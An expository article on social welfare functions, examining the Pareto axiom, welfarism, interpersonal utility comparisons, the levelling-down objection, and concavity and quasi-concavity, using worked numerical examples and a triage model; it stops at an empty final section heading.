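# Pareto optimality and concavity as axioms for social welfare functions

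## Social welfare functions and the utilities they combine

A social welfare function is a rule for judging how good an outcome is for a society, given how well off each member is. Economists use such functions to compare tax schedules, health programmes and other policies that help some people and hurt others. Of the many conditions theorists have proposed for these functions, two are very common. The Pareto axiom, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires the function to rank one outcome above another if it is better for everyone. Concavity requires that a further gain to one person count for less the better off that person already is. The two are easy to satisfy together in some settings and hard to reconcile in others.

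Take a society of two people and three possible outcomes:

- A = (10, 1)
- B = (5, 4)
- C = (4, 4)

In each pair, the first number is person 1's utility and the second is person 2's. Utility here measures how well off someone is, and higher numbers mean better lives. Which outcome is best?

B is better than C, because person 1 does better in B and person 2 does equally well in both. In moving from B to A, person 1 gains five units and person 2 loses three, and the two lists alone don't determine whether that is a good exchange. HET Website's *The Paretian System* describes three common ways to decide: adding the utilities, multiplying them, or looking only at the smallest.

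| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 9 | 8 | A, then B, then C |
| Product | 10 | 20 | 16 | B, then C, then A |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 4 | B and C tied, then A |

If a government tried to avoid choosing a rule by making only changes that hurt nobody, it would stay at A if it started at A and at B if it started at B, so the outcome would depend on the starting point. Kenneth Arrow objected in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) that this gives the status quo unjustified ethical authority. In his example, abolishing an excise tax and suitably redistributing income can make everyone better off, but many different redistributions would do that, and society still needs a criterion for choosing one.

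### Two things called a social welfare function

A utility profile is a list (u1, ..., un) of each person's utility in one outcome, though some authors use the term for a table of everyone's utilities in every outcome. A welfare function W assigns a number to each utility profile, and a higher number means a socially better outcome. The sum, the product and the minimum of the utilities are all welfare functions.

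The economist Abram Bergson introduced the social welfare function in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938), which he signed with his earlier surname, Burk. Economists at the time were trying to avoid comparing one person's utility with another's, so they could say that an outcome was wasteful but not which of many non-wasteful outcomes to choose. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), Bergson wanted a logically complete framework for that kind of evaluation, and the idea owes much of its fame to Paul Samuelson, who clarified and defended it in 1947. It is often called the Bergson-Samuelson function.

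Arrow then used the same name for a different kind of function, which takes everyone's *ranking* of the outcomes and returns a social ranking. In the example, person 1 ranks A above B above C, while person 2 ranks B and C equally and both above A. These rankings stay the same if A changes to (10, 3.9), where person 2 is only slightly worse off than under B, or to (5.1, 1), where person 1 is only slightly better off than under B. Arrow also required the function to compare two outcomes using only how people rank those two, so it must rank A against B the same way in all three cases. A function of utilities can rank them differently in each case. For example, the sum of utilities puts A above B in the first altered case (13.9 against 9) and below B in the second (6.1 against 9).

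Arrow proved that no rule of his kind meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, and economists have argued ever since about whether this also rules out Bergson's function. Igersheim (2019), in *The death of welfare economics*, traces the dispute and finds that Arrow insisted from the start that it did. Samuelson disagreed. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, reports the reply that Bergson's function expresses an ethical observer's judgement about one given set of preferences, whereas Arrow was modelling the design of political procedures. This describes the difference in purpose fairly, but it is a limited defence because later authors derived results like Arrow's for a single set of preferences as well. The more important difference is that Arrow's rule takes rankings as its input, which lack the information carried by utilities that can be compared across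 people. Below, "welfare function" means a function W of utilities, in the Bergson-Samuelson sense.

### Welfarism

If W takes only utilities as input, nothing else about an outcome can affect its rank. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen named this restriction welfarism and gave an example, retold by d'Aspremont, of how much it rules out.

A rich person has utility 10 and a poor person has 4. A redistributive tax would change these to 8 and 7. In a second case, a cheerful motorcyclist has utility 10 and a miserable pedestrian has 4. The motorcyclist falls into a ditch and is badly bruised. The pedestrian, who had no part in the accident, enjoys the sight so much that the utilities become 8 and 7. A welfarist must judge the two changes alike, so anyone who favours the tax because of these utilities must also consider the accident an improvement.

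Why accept such a thing? One reason is that it follows from conditions that look harmless one at a time. Suppose that a rule

1. produces a social ranking whatever utilities people turn out to have,
2. compares two outcomes by looking only at people's utilities in those two, and
3. treats two outcomes as equally good if everyone has the same utility in both.

Together, the three conditions require the rule to rank the tax against the status quo in the same way as the fall against the undisturbed ride. By condition 1, the rule must also cover an imaginary case in which the status quo and the ride both yield (10, 4), while the tax and the fall both yield (8, 7). By condition 3, the status quo in this case is exactly as good as the ride, and the tax is exactly as good as the fall. So the tax is better than the status quo if and only if the fall is better than the ride. By condition 2, the same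 rankings hold in the original cases, where the numbers are the same. d'Aspremont proves the general theorem, which holds whenever there are at least three outcomes.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, emphasize condition 3 most. They argue that if one outcome could be socially better than another without being better for anybody, society might make gestures that benefit no one and perhaps harm some.

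The motorcyclist example is still awkward, and how awkward depends on what utility measures. If it measures raw pleasure, the pedestrian's utility does rise to 7 and the objection has force. If it is a considered measure of how well a life is going, with malicious enjoyment left out, the pedestrian stays near 4 and the two cases no longer match. Economists disagree about what to leave out. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare*, would let utility include people's own views about fairness, and quotes Marc Fleurbaey's remark that the standard practice is to ignore feelings such as altruism and jealousy. Concavity is a condition on a function of utilities, so asking whether it fits with the Pareto axiom assumes welfarism.

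### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The utilities (10, 1) imply that person 1 is much better off than person 2 only if both people are measured on the same scale. Nebel (2023) points out in *Ethics without numbers* that there is no one true number for a person's well-being, just as there is none for an object's mass, which may be 2 in kilograms and 2,000 in grams.

Suppose each person's utility has its own scale, unrelated to the other's. Then multiplying all of person 2's numbers by ten leaves the facts unchanged. The outcomes become A = (10, 10), B = (5, 40) and C = (4, 40). The sum now ranks A last instead of first (20 against 45 and 44), while the minimum ranks A first instead of last. The product still ranks B first, but its ranking depends on the zero point. Adding 10 to person 2's original numbers gives products of 110 for A, 70 for B and 56 for C. So without some link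 between the scales, these rules cannot determine whether (10, 1) is better than (5, 4). Blackorby and Bossert conclude that reasonable principles for social evaluation need comparisons between people.

Such comparisons come in several strengths, and each supports different rules.

A comparison of levels is a claim like "in A, person 1 is better off than person 2". It remains true when the same order-preserving function is applied to everyone's utilities. For example, suppose the utilities are (10, 1) in A and (5, 4) in B. Taking square roots changes them to (3.16, 1) and (2.24, 2). B has the higher minimum both before and after, but A has the higher sum before (11 against 9) and B has it after (4.24 against 4.16). Ranking by the sum therefore requires more information than comparisons of levels provide.

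A comparison of gains is a claim like "moving from B to A helps person 1 more than it hurts person 2". It needs a common unit but no common zero. If person 1 gains five units and person 2 loses three, the sum of utilities is two units higher in A than in B, and adding 10 to person 2's utilities alone doesn't change that difference. In this example, though, the addition changes which option has the higher minimum utility, from B to A.

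A comparison of ratios is a claim like "in A, person 1 is ten times as well off as person 2". It needs a common unit and a meaningful zero, such as a poverty line. If the zero is arbitrary, we can add 10 to everybody's utility, which changes A from (10, 1) to (20, 11) and "ten times" to less than twice. The product of utilities also depends on the zero. It was higher for B before the shift, but afterwards it is 220 for A and 210 for B.

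| Comparison | Changes of scale that leave it true | Which of the three rules survive |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Minimum |
| Gains | One common multiplier, plus a separate constant for each person | Sum |
| Ratios | One common multiplier and nothing else | Sum, product and minimum |

This matters especially for concavity. Adding up the square roots of utilities, rather than the utilities themselves, is a simple way to give less weight to the gains of the well-off. That total is higher for B than for A, but adding 10 to everyone's utility makes it higher for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that every rule that raises utilities to a power between 0 and 1 before adding them requires comparisons of ratios, whereas the plain sum requires only comparisons of gains.

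The British economist Lionel Robbins thought these comparisons were value judgements with no place in economic science. According to the HET Website, Roy Harrod replied that on this view economists could not even recommend repealing the Corn Laws, Britain's old restrictions on grain imports, because some people lost by the repeal.

Attempts to compare different people's utilities objectively have faced objections. One proposal was to count the just-noticeable steps between two options on each person's own scale and treat every step as equal across people. d'Aspremont repeats a counterexample by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which two voters rank a hundred candidates, only two of whom can win. One voter makes fine distinctions and sees 99 steps between those two. The other cares about a single issue, sorts the candidates into two groups, and sees one step. Counting steps would let the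 first voter decide, but the count does not show that the first voter cares more. Another approach is to ask whether one would rather be in person 1's position in one outcome or in person 2's position in another. d'Aspremont considers this the most fruitful approach formally, but notes that it gives only one person's view.

### Utility from choices among lotteries

The standard way in economics to put numbers on a person's preferences is to look at their choices under risk. A lottery here means any prospect whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

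Suppose person 1 can have B for certain or a ticket that yields A with probability 1/6 and C with probability 5/6, and finds the two equally attractive. Set the utility of C at 4 and that of A at 10. The ticket's expected utility is then

(1/6) × 10 + (5/6) × 4 = 5

and so B must have utility 5 as well. This is one way to arrive at the 5 in the example. If the chance of A rises to one half, the ticket is worth (1/2) × 10 + (1/2) × 4 = 7, and person 1 will take it in preference to B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has a utility scale of this kind, and economists call the numbers on it von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

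The 4 and the 10 were arbitrary. Setting C at 0 and A at 1 would put B at 1/6 and imply the same choices. On any such scale, the step from C to A is six times as large as the step from C to B for person 1. The method therefore lets us compare one person's gains with each other, but not with another person's gains. Person 2 finds B and C equally good and A worse, and choices among lotteries over these three outcomes could reveal nothing more, so the utilities 1 and 4 could as well be 0 and 100.

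Putting both people on one scale therefore requires a further judgement. We assume below that this judgement has been made for A, B and C, so the numbers are comparable between the two people and zero means the same thing for both.

### The question about the two axioms

We want to know whether W can favour everything that is better for all and also give less weight to further gains of the well-off. The sum does only the first, because it gives an extra unit the same weight for someone at 10 as for someone at 1. The minimum gives person 1's further gains no weight once person 1 is ahead of person 2, so it ties B with C even though person 1 prefers B and person 2 loses nothing.

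The sum of square roots does better, giving 4.24 for B, 4.16 for A and 4 for C. B ranks above C because person 1 gains and nobody loses. B also ranks above A because, moving from B to A, person 1's rise from 5 to 10 adds only 0.93 to the total, while person 2's fall from 4 to 1 subtracts 1. The answer is yes in this simple case, where outcomes are certain and one comparable number sums up each person's life. It is much less clear when outcomes are risky, when people consume several goods and have different tastes, or when the people affected include infinitely many future generations.

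## The Pareto axiom

Blackorby and Bossert define three versions of the Pareto axiom. For two utility profiles u and v, and a welfare function W, they amount to the following:

- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone's utility is higher in u than in v, then W(u) > W(v).
- **Strong Pareto:** if at least one person's utility is higher in u and nobody's is lower, then W(u) > W(v).
- **Pareto indifference:** two outcomes that give everyone the same utility are equally good (condition 3 in the argument for welfarism above).

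Strong Pareto requires W to be higher at B = (5, 4) than at C = (4, 4), because person 1 gains and person 2 doesn't lose. Weak Pareto requires nothing here, because person 2 doesn't gain. Pareto indifference requires nothing either, because person 1's utilities differ. Every welfare function satisfies Pareto indifference, so the choice is between weak and strong Pareto. Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, since a change that helps everyone helps someone and hurts nobody.

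The minimum satisfies weak Pareto. Suppose everyone is better off in u than in v, and person k is the worst off in u. Then the minimum of u is k's utility in u, which is higher than k's utility in v, which is at least the minimum of v. But the minimum fails strong Pareto, because it ties B with C. A rule called leximin avoids this by comparing the second-worst-off people when the worst-off are tied, so it ranks B above C. However, leximin is discontinuous. It ranks (5, 4) above (4, 4) but (5, 3.999) below (4, 4), and would do so even if the 5 were a million.

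The Pareto axiom must require W to strictly increase in some cases. If it required only that W never fall when nobody loses, a function that assigns the number 7 to every profile would satisfy it.

The exact wording also matters if some lives are hard to compare. Strong Pareto applies when an outcome is better for someone and *at least as good* for everyone else, but many authors write *not worse* instead. For numbers the two phrases mean the same thing. Suppose, though, that a lawyer's life and a musician's life are "on a par": neither is better, they are not exactly equal, and a small raise for the lawyer would not settle the matter. The philosopher Brian Hedden shows that the "not worse" wording then produces cycles. Here is one:

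| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Lawyer with raise | Musician | Lawyer |
| Y | Lawyer | Lawyer with raise | Musician |
| Z | Musician | Lawyer | Lawyer with raise |

X is better than Y for person 1 and not worse for the others, so X ranks above Y. Similarly, Y ranks above Z because of person 2, and Z ranks above X because of person 3, which creates a cycle. Requiring "at least as good" instead of "not worse" avoids the cycle, because a musician's life is not at least as good as a lawyer's.

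### Pareto-optimal outcomes

The Pareto axiom is a property of W, whereas Pareto optimality is a property of an outcome. A feasible outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without someone losing. If the feasible outcomes are A = (10, 1), B and C, then A and B are Pareto-optimal and C is not. If B becomes unavailable, C becomes Pareto-optimal because the only alternative, A, is worse for person 2, even though nobody's utility in C has changed. The set of Pareto-optimal outcomes is called the Pareto frontier.

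Any feasible outcome that maximises a strongly Paretian W is Pareto-optimal. Suppose x maximises W but is not Pareto-optimal. Then some feasible y gives someone more and nobody less, so W(y) > W(x), which is a contradiction.

If W satisfies only weak Pareto, the same argument shows only that no feasible outcome is better than x for everyone. Maximizing the minimum, for example, could select C when B is available.

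A set of feasible utility profiles is convex if any mixture of two profiles in the set is also feasible. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from the well-known result that if a convex set includes its boundary, every Pareto-optimal profile in it maximises some weighted sum of utilities, such as 3u1 + 4u2, whose weights are zero or positive, and not all zero.

For example, let the feasible profiles be all pairs of non-negative numbers with u1² + u2² ≤ 100. The frontier is a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The point (6, 8) maximises 3u1 + 4u2, so its supporting weights are 3 and 4. These weights reflect the rate of exchange along the frontier near (6, 8), where person 1 can gain about 0.04 if person 2 gives up about 0.03. Every point on the frontier has its own supporting weights, so having such weights is not a reason to choose one point over another.

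Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights misses some Pareto-optimal outcomes. The point (10, 0), for example, maximises a weighted sum only if person 2's weight is zero, since with any positive weight, moving a little way round the curve would increase the sum. But allowing zero weights also lets in some outcomes that aren't Pareto-optimal. If person 1 can have up to 10 and person 2 up to 5, independently of each other, then the weights (1, 0) make (10, 0) as good as (10, 5).

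Che and colleagues close this gap by maximising one weighted sum, then another among the outcomes that tied for first, and so on, with positive weights for everyone in the last round. They prove that an outcome in a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal if and only if it survives some such sequence of rounds. From the weights they also build a concave welfare function that the outcome maximises, so even (10, 0) is the best outcome according to some concave function.

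Convexity is essential to these results. Suppose the only options are A = (10, 1), B = (5, 4) and D = (1, 10). All three are Pareto-optimal, but no weights give B the highest weighted sum. B matches A only if person 2's weight is at least 5/3 of person 1's, and it matches D only if person 1's weight is at least 3/2 of person 2's, so each weight would have to be larger than the other. A coin toss between A and D would give each person an expected utility of 5.5, more than either gets in B. Allowing all such lotteries makes the set of achievable utilities convex, though whether society should rank lotteries by expected utility is a separate question, which Harsanyi's theorem addresses.

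### Is the axiom a requirement of fairness?

Weak Pareto is compatible with the dictatorial function W = u1, which depends only on person 1's utility. Strong Pareto rules this function out because it requires W to rise whenever someone gains and no one loses. For example, if person 2's utility rises from 4 to 9 while person 1's stays at 5, W must rise.

Strong Pareto allows a person's utility to count for very little. For example, the function 1000u1 + u2 satisfies it. If there are ten units of utility to divide, maximizing this function gives them all to person 1. The result, (10, 0), is Pareto-optimal, as is every other complete division. Adding anonymity, the condition that swapping two people's utilities leaves W unchanged, excludes such unequal weights. But the sum u1 + u2 satisfies both conditions and ranks (10, 0) and (5, 5) as equally good, so preferring (5, 5) requires a further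 principle.

The axiom also does not protect anyone from being harmed. It applies only when nobody loses, so a strongly Paretian W may rank A above B even though person 2 loses, as the sum does.

### Minimising inequality alone

A rule that always chooses the outcome with the least inequality violates the axiom. In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) discuss how grid operators can fairly limit the output of household solar panels. They consider the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, which for two people they compute as the gap between the utilities divided by their sum. It is 0 for (1, 1) and 1/3 for (2, 1), so an operator who minimises it will choose (1, 1), although (2, 1) is better for one household and worse for neither.

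Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, has the same problem:

| Profile | Gini index | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B = (5, 4) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 9 |
| (50, 40) | 0.11 | 25 | 90 |

Minimising either index means choosing C over B, which violates strong Pareto. It also means choosing C over (50, 40), which violates weak Pareto too, because both people are at least ten times as well off under (50, 40). Matt and colleagues present their own example as a conflict with weak Pareto, but it conflicts only with strong Pareto, because the second household has 1 in both cases.

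Minimising an inequality index can violate the Pareto axiom only when the choice affects the total. If the total is fixed, as when dividing ten units, nobody can gain unless someone loses. An index can still be one term in the social welfare function W. Subtracting the variance from the mean respects the axiom only within a limited range of utilities, but other combinations respect it more widely, as an example below shows.

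### The levelling-down objection

Moving from B to C is a case of levelling down. It reduces inequality by making the better-off worse off, and it helps nobody. Hardly anyone recommends this, but people disagree about whether it is good in any respect.

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the objection. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, directs it at people who think inequality is bad in itself, apart from effects such as envy or domination. His example is a population in which some people are blind and others sighted. The argument runs roughly as follows:

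1. If inequality is bad in itself, any change that removes it is an improvement in one respect.
2. Blinding the sighted would remove an inequality and benefit nobody.
3. So if inequality is bad in itself, blinding the sighted would be an improvement in one respect.
4. Blinding the sighted would not be an improvement in any respect.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of "bad in itself", so most of the debate is about premise 4.

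A common response is that egalitarians also care about how well off people are. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that blinding everyone would be better in one respect but thinks it would be much worse overall. This does not refute premise 4, but it matters for the Pareto axiom, which is only about overall rankings. Parfit distinguishes Strong from Moderate Egalitarians. The strong view violates the axiom because it holds that extra inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for nobody. The moderate view satisfies the axiom because it holds that the gains always outweigh the inequality in such cases.

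One way to model the two views is to let W be the sum of the utilities minus k times the gap between them. The profiles below are Parfit's, with each half of the population treated as one person.

| Profile | Sum | Gap | W with k = 0.6 | W with k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| (100, 200) | 300 | 100 | 240 | 180 |
| (70, 200) | 270 | 130 | 192 | 114 |

If W is the sum of two people's welfare minus k times the gap between them, an extra unit for the better-off person changes W by 1 − k. With k = 0.6, W always rises, and it satisfies strong Pareto. This is a Moderate view, which still gives weight to equality, since it ranks (70, 200) below (100, 100) despite the larger total. With k = 1.2, W falls whenever the better-off person gains, which is the Strong view.

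Mack (2023), in *Two Demands upon Luck Egalitarians*, demands that egalitarians explain how they weigh inequality against other values. This is reasonable, because the belief that inequality is bad does not tell us whether k should be 0.6 or 1.2. Parfit concedes that people who value both equality and utility have no principled way to weigh one against the other.

Parfit (2012) thinks egalitarians cannot stop at the overall ranking and ignore what is better "in one respect", because a moral theory can also be wrong about *which facts* make outcomes better or worse. If the blindness of the formerly sighted adds nothing good, a theory on which it is a small plus is mistaken even if its final ranking is right.

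Temkin therefore attacks premise 4 itself. He thinks it gets much of its force from the Slogan, his name for the principle that one outcome can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He offers two main counterexamples.

In the first, a generation can either use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later who will live much better lives. The later children would be different people, so using up the resources is worse for nobody who ever exists, but it still seems the worse policy. This is a serious problem for the unrestricted Slogan, though its defenders can limit it to cases where the same people exist either way. The Pareto axiom already has that limit, since it compares the utilities of a fixed list of people.

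In the second counterexample, the same people exist in both outcomes. In one afterlife, saints and sinners fare as they deserve. In another, the saints fare just as well, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet Temkin thinks it is worse as regards justice. He also denies that it is better overall, so he rejects strong Pareto as well as the Slogan. If injustice can be bad without being bad for anyone, perhaps inequality can too. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) holds that inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own.

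The philosopher John Broome replies that injustice is bad for the saints, so they are worse off. Temkin answers that the saints might never learn of the sinners' good fortune, or might be pleased about it. He also removes the saints from the example, leaving only sinners who fare far better than they deserve. Broome sees no injustice there, because he takes desert to be about how people fare relative to one another. Temkin objects that punishing a trivial offence severely is unjust however others are treated, which suggests that desert is partly absolute.

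Using Broome's reply to defend the levelling-down objection would also give egalitarians a response. If being treated unjustly makes your life go worse, an egalitarian can claim that unfair inequality does too. Blinding the sighted would then benefit the blind in one respect, and premise 2 would be false.

Even if the saints show that the Slogan is false, it doesn't follow that equality matters in itself. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) bases the objection on a narrower premise, which distinguishes ideals by whether they tie value to individuals in a particular way. With that premise, one could keep desert and reject equality. Parfit doesn't rely on the Slogan. He thinks it has less force than the objection it is supposed to support, and he considers the objection strong but not decisive. So premise 4 has to rest on our reaction to cases like the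 blinding, and Temkin doesn't share that reaction.

Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how others fare. On this view, there is nothing good about levelling down. Temkin reports Ingmar Persson's argument that the Priority View also departs from the spirit of the Slogan, because it counts a benefit to a worse-off person as a greater improvement than an equal benefit to someone better off. That is true, but the departure is smaller. The Priority View changes how much a benefit counts, but no change is an improvement on this view unless somebody benefits, so it remains compatible with both the Slogan and strong Pareto.

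A last option is to follow the Pareto axiom where it applies and choose the more equal outcome everywhere else. The simplest version of this view is incoherent because it ranks outcomes in a cycle. Let E = (3.9, 4.5). B is better than C by strong Pareto. The axiom doesn't rank E against either B or C, so the more equal outcome is better in each case. C is therefore better than E, and E, with a gap of 0.6, is better than B, with a gap of 1. *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism* (2004) contains a more general result: given some widely accepted assumptions, views of this kind are either incoherent or, like leximin, focus exclusively on the worst-off person affected.

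### Is the axiom's appeal overstated?

Temkin thinks the Slogan is also a large part of why it seems irrational to pass up a Pareto improvement. If so, his counterexamples to the Slogan weaken the case for the Pareto axiom. But Moderate Egalitarians, who reject the Slogan, still have a reason to accept the axiom, because they think the gains outweigh the added inequality.

Hockett (2008), in *Pareto versus Welfare*, argues that the axiom has no content until someone specifies what "better off" means, and that its implications depend mostly on that definition. In the earlier example, a motorcyclist falls into a ditch to the delight of a miserable pedestrian. If the motorcyclist is unhurt and soon forgets about it, the utilities might go from (10, 4) to (10, 7), and Strong Pareto then implies that the fall was an improvement. Many people would disagree, but they can keep the axiom by leaving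 malicious enjoyment out of utility, as before. The axiom seems so hard to reject partly because we can change the meaning of "better off" whenever we dislike what the axiom implies.

Hockett goes further and argues that a complete social evaluation can't satisfy the axiom if "better off" just means "gets more of what they prefer". Choosing whose preferences to count, and how to combine them, requires a standard of fairness that is not itself a preference. He thinks W should include that standard explicitly, and rank a society that seeks out and applies the right one above an otherwise identical society that doesn't. Two outcomes that satisfy each person's preferences to the same degree could then differ in value, contrary to Pareto indifference. Hockett is convincing that the choice requires a standard of fairness, but less convincing that W should include it, because our reasons for choosing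 a formula don't have to be among its inputs. For example, someone can choose the sum of square roots because it seems fair, and then use it to rank outcomes by utilities alone.

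## Concavity and the diminishing value of further gains

Under the sum of square roots, raising one person's utility from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to W, while raising another's from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. The person at 9 would have to gain about 2.7 units to add 0.41. Strong Pareto requires only that both additions be positive, while concavity restricts their size.

A welfare function W is **concave** if, for any two profiles u and v and any fraction t between 0 and 1,

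W(tu + (1 − t)v) ≥ tW(u) + (1 − t)W(v)

Concavity means that W at a weighted average of two profiles is at least the same weighted average of their W values. For example, the profile halfway between A = (10, 1) and B = (5, 4) is (7.5, 2.5). If W is the sum of square roots, its value there is 4.32, which is more than 4.20, the average of its values at A and B. There may be no policy that produces the halfway profile, and it differs from a coin toss between A and B, which ends in one or the other.

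W is **strictly concave** if the inequality is strict whenever u and v differ and t is neither 0 nor 1. The sum of square roots is strictly concave. The plain sum is concave but not strictly, because its value at the profile halfway between A and B is 10, the same as the average of its values at A and B. So concavity alone allows every unit of utility to count the same, while strict concavity guarantees that a further gain counts for less the better off the recipient already is. The minimum is also concave but not strictly. The maximum, which is the utility of the best-off member, isn't concave, because it is 10 at both (10, 1) and (1, 10) but only 5.5 halfway between them.

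### Slopes and curvature

If W is smooth, there are two other ways to state the definition. The first uses tangent planes. Near any profile u, we can approximate W by a flat surface with the same height and the same slopes. W is concave exactly when this surface never lies below W:

W(v) ≤ W(u) + W₁(u)(v₁ − u₁) + ... + Wₙ(u)(vₙ − uₙ)

Here Wᵢ(u) is the rate at which W rises with person i's utility at u, or the weight of a small gain to that person.

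Take the sum of square roots at B = (5, 4). The weights are 0.224 for person 1 and 0.25 for person 2. A move to A gives person 1 five more units and costs person 2 three, so the flat surface puts W at A at

4.24 + 5 × 0.224 − 3 × 0.25 = 4.60

The true value is 4.16. An analyst who valued the whole move at the weights that apply at B would wrongly conclude that A is better than B. When W is concave, this flat estimate can overstate the new value but never understate it, so if it shows no improvement, the move does not raise W.

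The second way to check concavity uses the Hessian, the table of W's second derivatives, which measure how its slopes change. W is concave exactly when it never curves upwards in any direction, including directions in which several people's utilities change at once. For two people, this means that at every point W₁₁ and W₂₂ are zero or negative and W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂² is zero or positive. At B the sum of square roots has W₁₁ = −0.022, W₂₂ = −0.031 and W₁₂ = 0, so it meets these conditions there.

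Concavity does not determine how fast the weight on a person's further gains falls as they become better off. Suppose welfare W is the sum of f(u) over people, for some increasing concave f. Wagner and Meir (2024), in *Distribution Aggregation via Continuous Thiele's Rules*, measure this speed by the index −u f″(u)/f′(u), which they call the inequality aversion of f. If the index is a constant λ, a small gain to someone k times as well off has 1/k^λ times the weight. For someone nine times as well off, the square root (λ = 1/2) gives a third of the weight, the logarithm (λ = 1) a ninth, and −1/u (λ = 2) one eighty-first.

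One application is a vote on how to divide a public budget, where a voter's satisfaction u is the share of the budget spent as that voter wants. Suppose 80 voters want all of it to go to a park and 20 want all of it to go to a library. The sum of satisfactions is highest when the park gets everything. Maximizing the sum of their square roots instead gives the park 94%, and maximizing the sum of their logarithms gives it 80%, the same as its share of the voters. Maximizing the sum of −1/u gives it 67%. As λ grows without limit, the split approaches half and half.

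### Gains to one person and gains to everyone

A social welfare function can be concave in each person's utility separately without being concave overall. For example, the product u1·u2 is linear in each person's utility when the other's is fixed, so neither person's gains have increasing returns. But the product is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so concavity requires at least 0.5 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the product is only 0.25.

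The product W = u₁u₂ is not concave because a gain for one person increases the value of a gain for the other. An extra unit for person 1 adds u₂ to W, so it adds more when person 2 is better off. W therefore curves upwards when both gain together. In the Hessian, W₁₁ and W₂₂ are both zero but W₁₂ is 1, so W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂² is −1, whereas concavity requires it to be at least zero.

Strictly diminishing returns for each person do not guarantee that W is concave. If W is the product of two people's utilities, each raised to the power 0.9, further gains to one person add less and less to W while the other's utility is fixed. But W at the midpoint between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is only 0.29, below the endpoints' average of 0.5. If W is a sum of separate functions, one for each person, the utilities do not interact, so it is enough to check that each function is concave.

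The square root of the product is concave. It is 0, 0.5 and 1 at the three profiles, which just meets the requirement. Taking a square root preserves order, so the product and its square root rank all profiles identically. When all utilities are positive, the sum of their logarithms also gives this ranking, because it equals the logarithm of the product. The sum of logarithms is strictly concave, so the same ranking can be represented by a function that isn't concave, one that is, and one that is strictly concave. The rate of trade-off between one person's utility and another's is the same for all three functions. At A = (10, 1), a small gain to person 2 is worth ten times the same gain to person 1.

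### What belongs to the ranking

We therefore need a version of concavity that depends only on how W ranks profiles. W is **quasi-concave** if a mixture of two profiles is never ranked below the worse of them:

W(tu + (1 − t)v) ≥ the smaller of W(u) and W(v)

Every concave function is quasi-concave, since an average of two numbers is at least the smaller one. The converse is false, and the product is a counterexample. A simpler one is the square of the sum, (u1 + u2)², which curves upwards but ranks profiles as the sum does.

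In a diagram with one person's utility on each axis, quasi-concavity means that social indifference curves, which connect profiles that W ranks as equally good, are straight or bow towards the origin. The HET Website explains the bowed shape as a way of giving less weight to extreme distributions because equity is socially desirable. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, adopt a similar condition as an axiom. If two unequal profiles are each better than giving everyone c, then any mixture of the two must also be better than giving everyone c. They argue that a mixture is less unequal than the more unequal of the two profiles, so if the inequality was acceptable before mixing, it should be acceptable afterwards.

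Concavity also restricts the sizes of improvements. The table shows how much each of the three functions rises when both people's utilities increase together.

| Function | Everyone from 1 to 2 | Everyone from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 3 | 5 |
| Square root of the product | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of logarithms | 1.39 | 0.81 |

Two welfare functions can rank every outcome the same way and still disagree about whether the second of two equal gains improves welfare more than the first, equally or less. This disagreement makes no difference when choosing among outcomes known in advance. It matters when someone averages welfare over the possible results of a risky policy, because the average depends on the sizes of the improvements. A concave representation also has a practical advantage. Wagner and Meir note that every local maximum of a concave function is a global one, so a computer that improves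 the outcome step by step can't get stuck at a lower one. For example, anyone looking for the outcome with the highest product of utilities can search for the highest sum of their logarithms instead.

Can we always replace a quasi-concave function by a concave one that ranks profiles the same way? No, and Echenique and colleagues supply a good example. Their subject is triage. Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but in a crisis they try to save as many lives as possible. The model captures this with a W that blends the average and the minimum, where the weight on the minimum is the level of W itself:

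W = (1 − W) × average + W × minimum

Utilities here are survival probabilities between 0 and 1. Solving for W gives average/(1 + average − minimum), so (0.8, 0.4) has W = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, as does (0.65, 0.45). The ranking satisfies the mixing axiom and is quasi-concave, but no concave function represents it.

1. The profiles (0.65, 0.45) and (0.8, 0.4) lie on the same straight stretch of a social indifference curve.
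2. The tangent plane of a concave function at one of these profiles is level along that stretch, so it also touches the function at the other.
3. A concave function must therefore have the same slopes at both profiles.
4. Reaching W = 0.6 requires adding 0.11 to each person's utility at the first profile and 0.12 at the second. The 11 to 12 ratio persists for smaller steps, so the slopes are not the same.

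A concave function can represent the ranking only if the straight stretches of the indifference curves are parallel, and in the triage model their slope changes as welfare rises. Someone who wants to give the worst off more priority in good times than in bad may therefore be able to accept quasi-concavity but not concavity.

### Money, utility and social value

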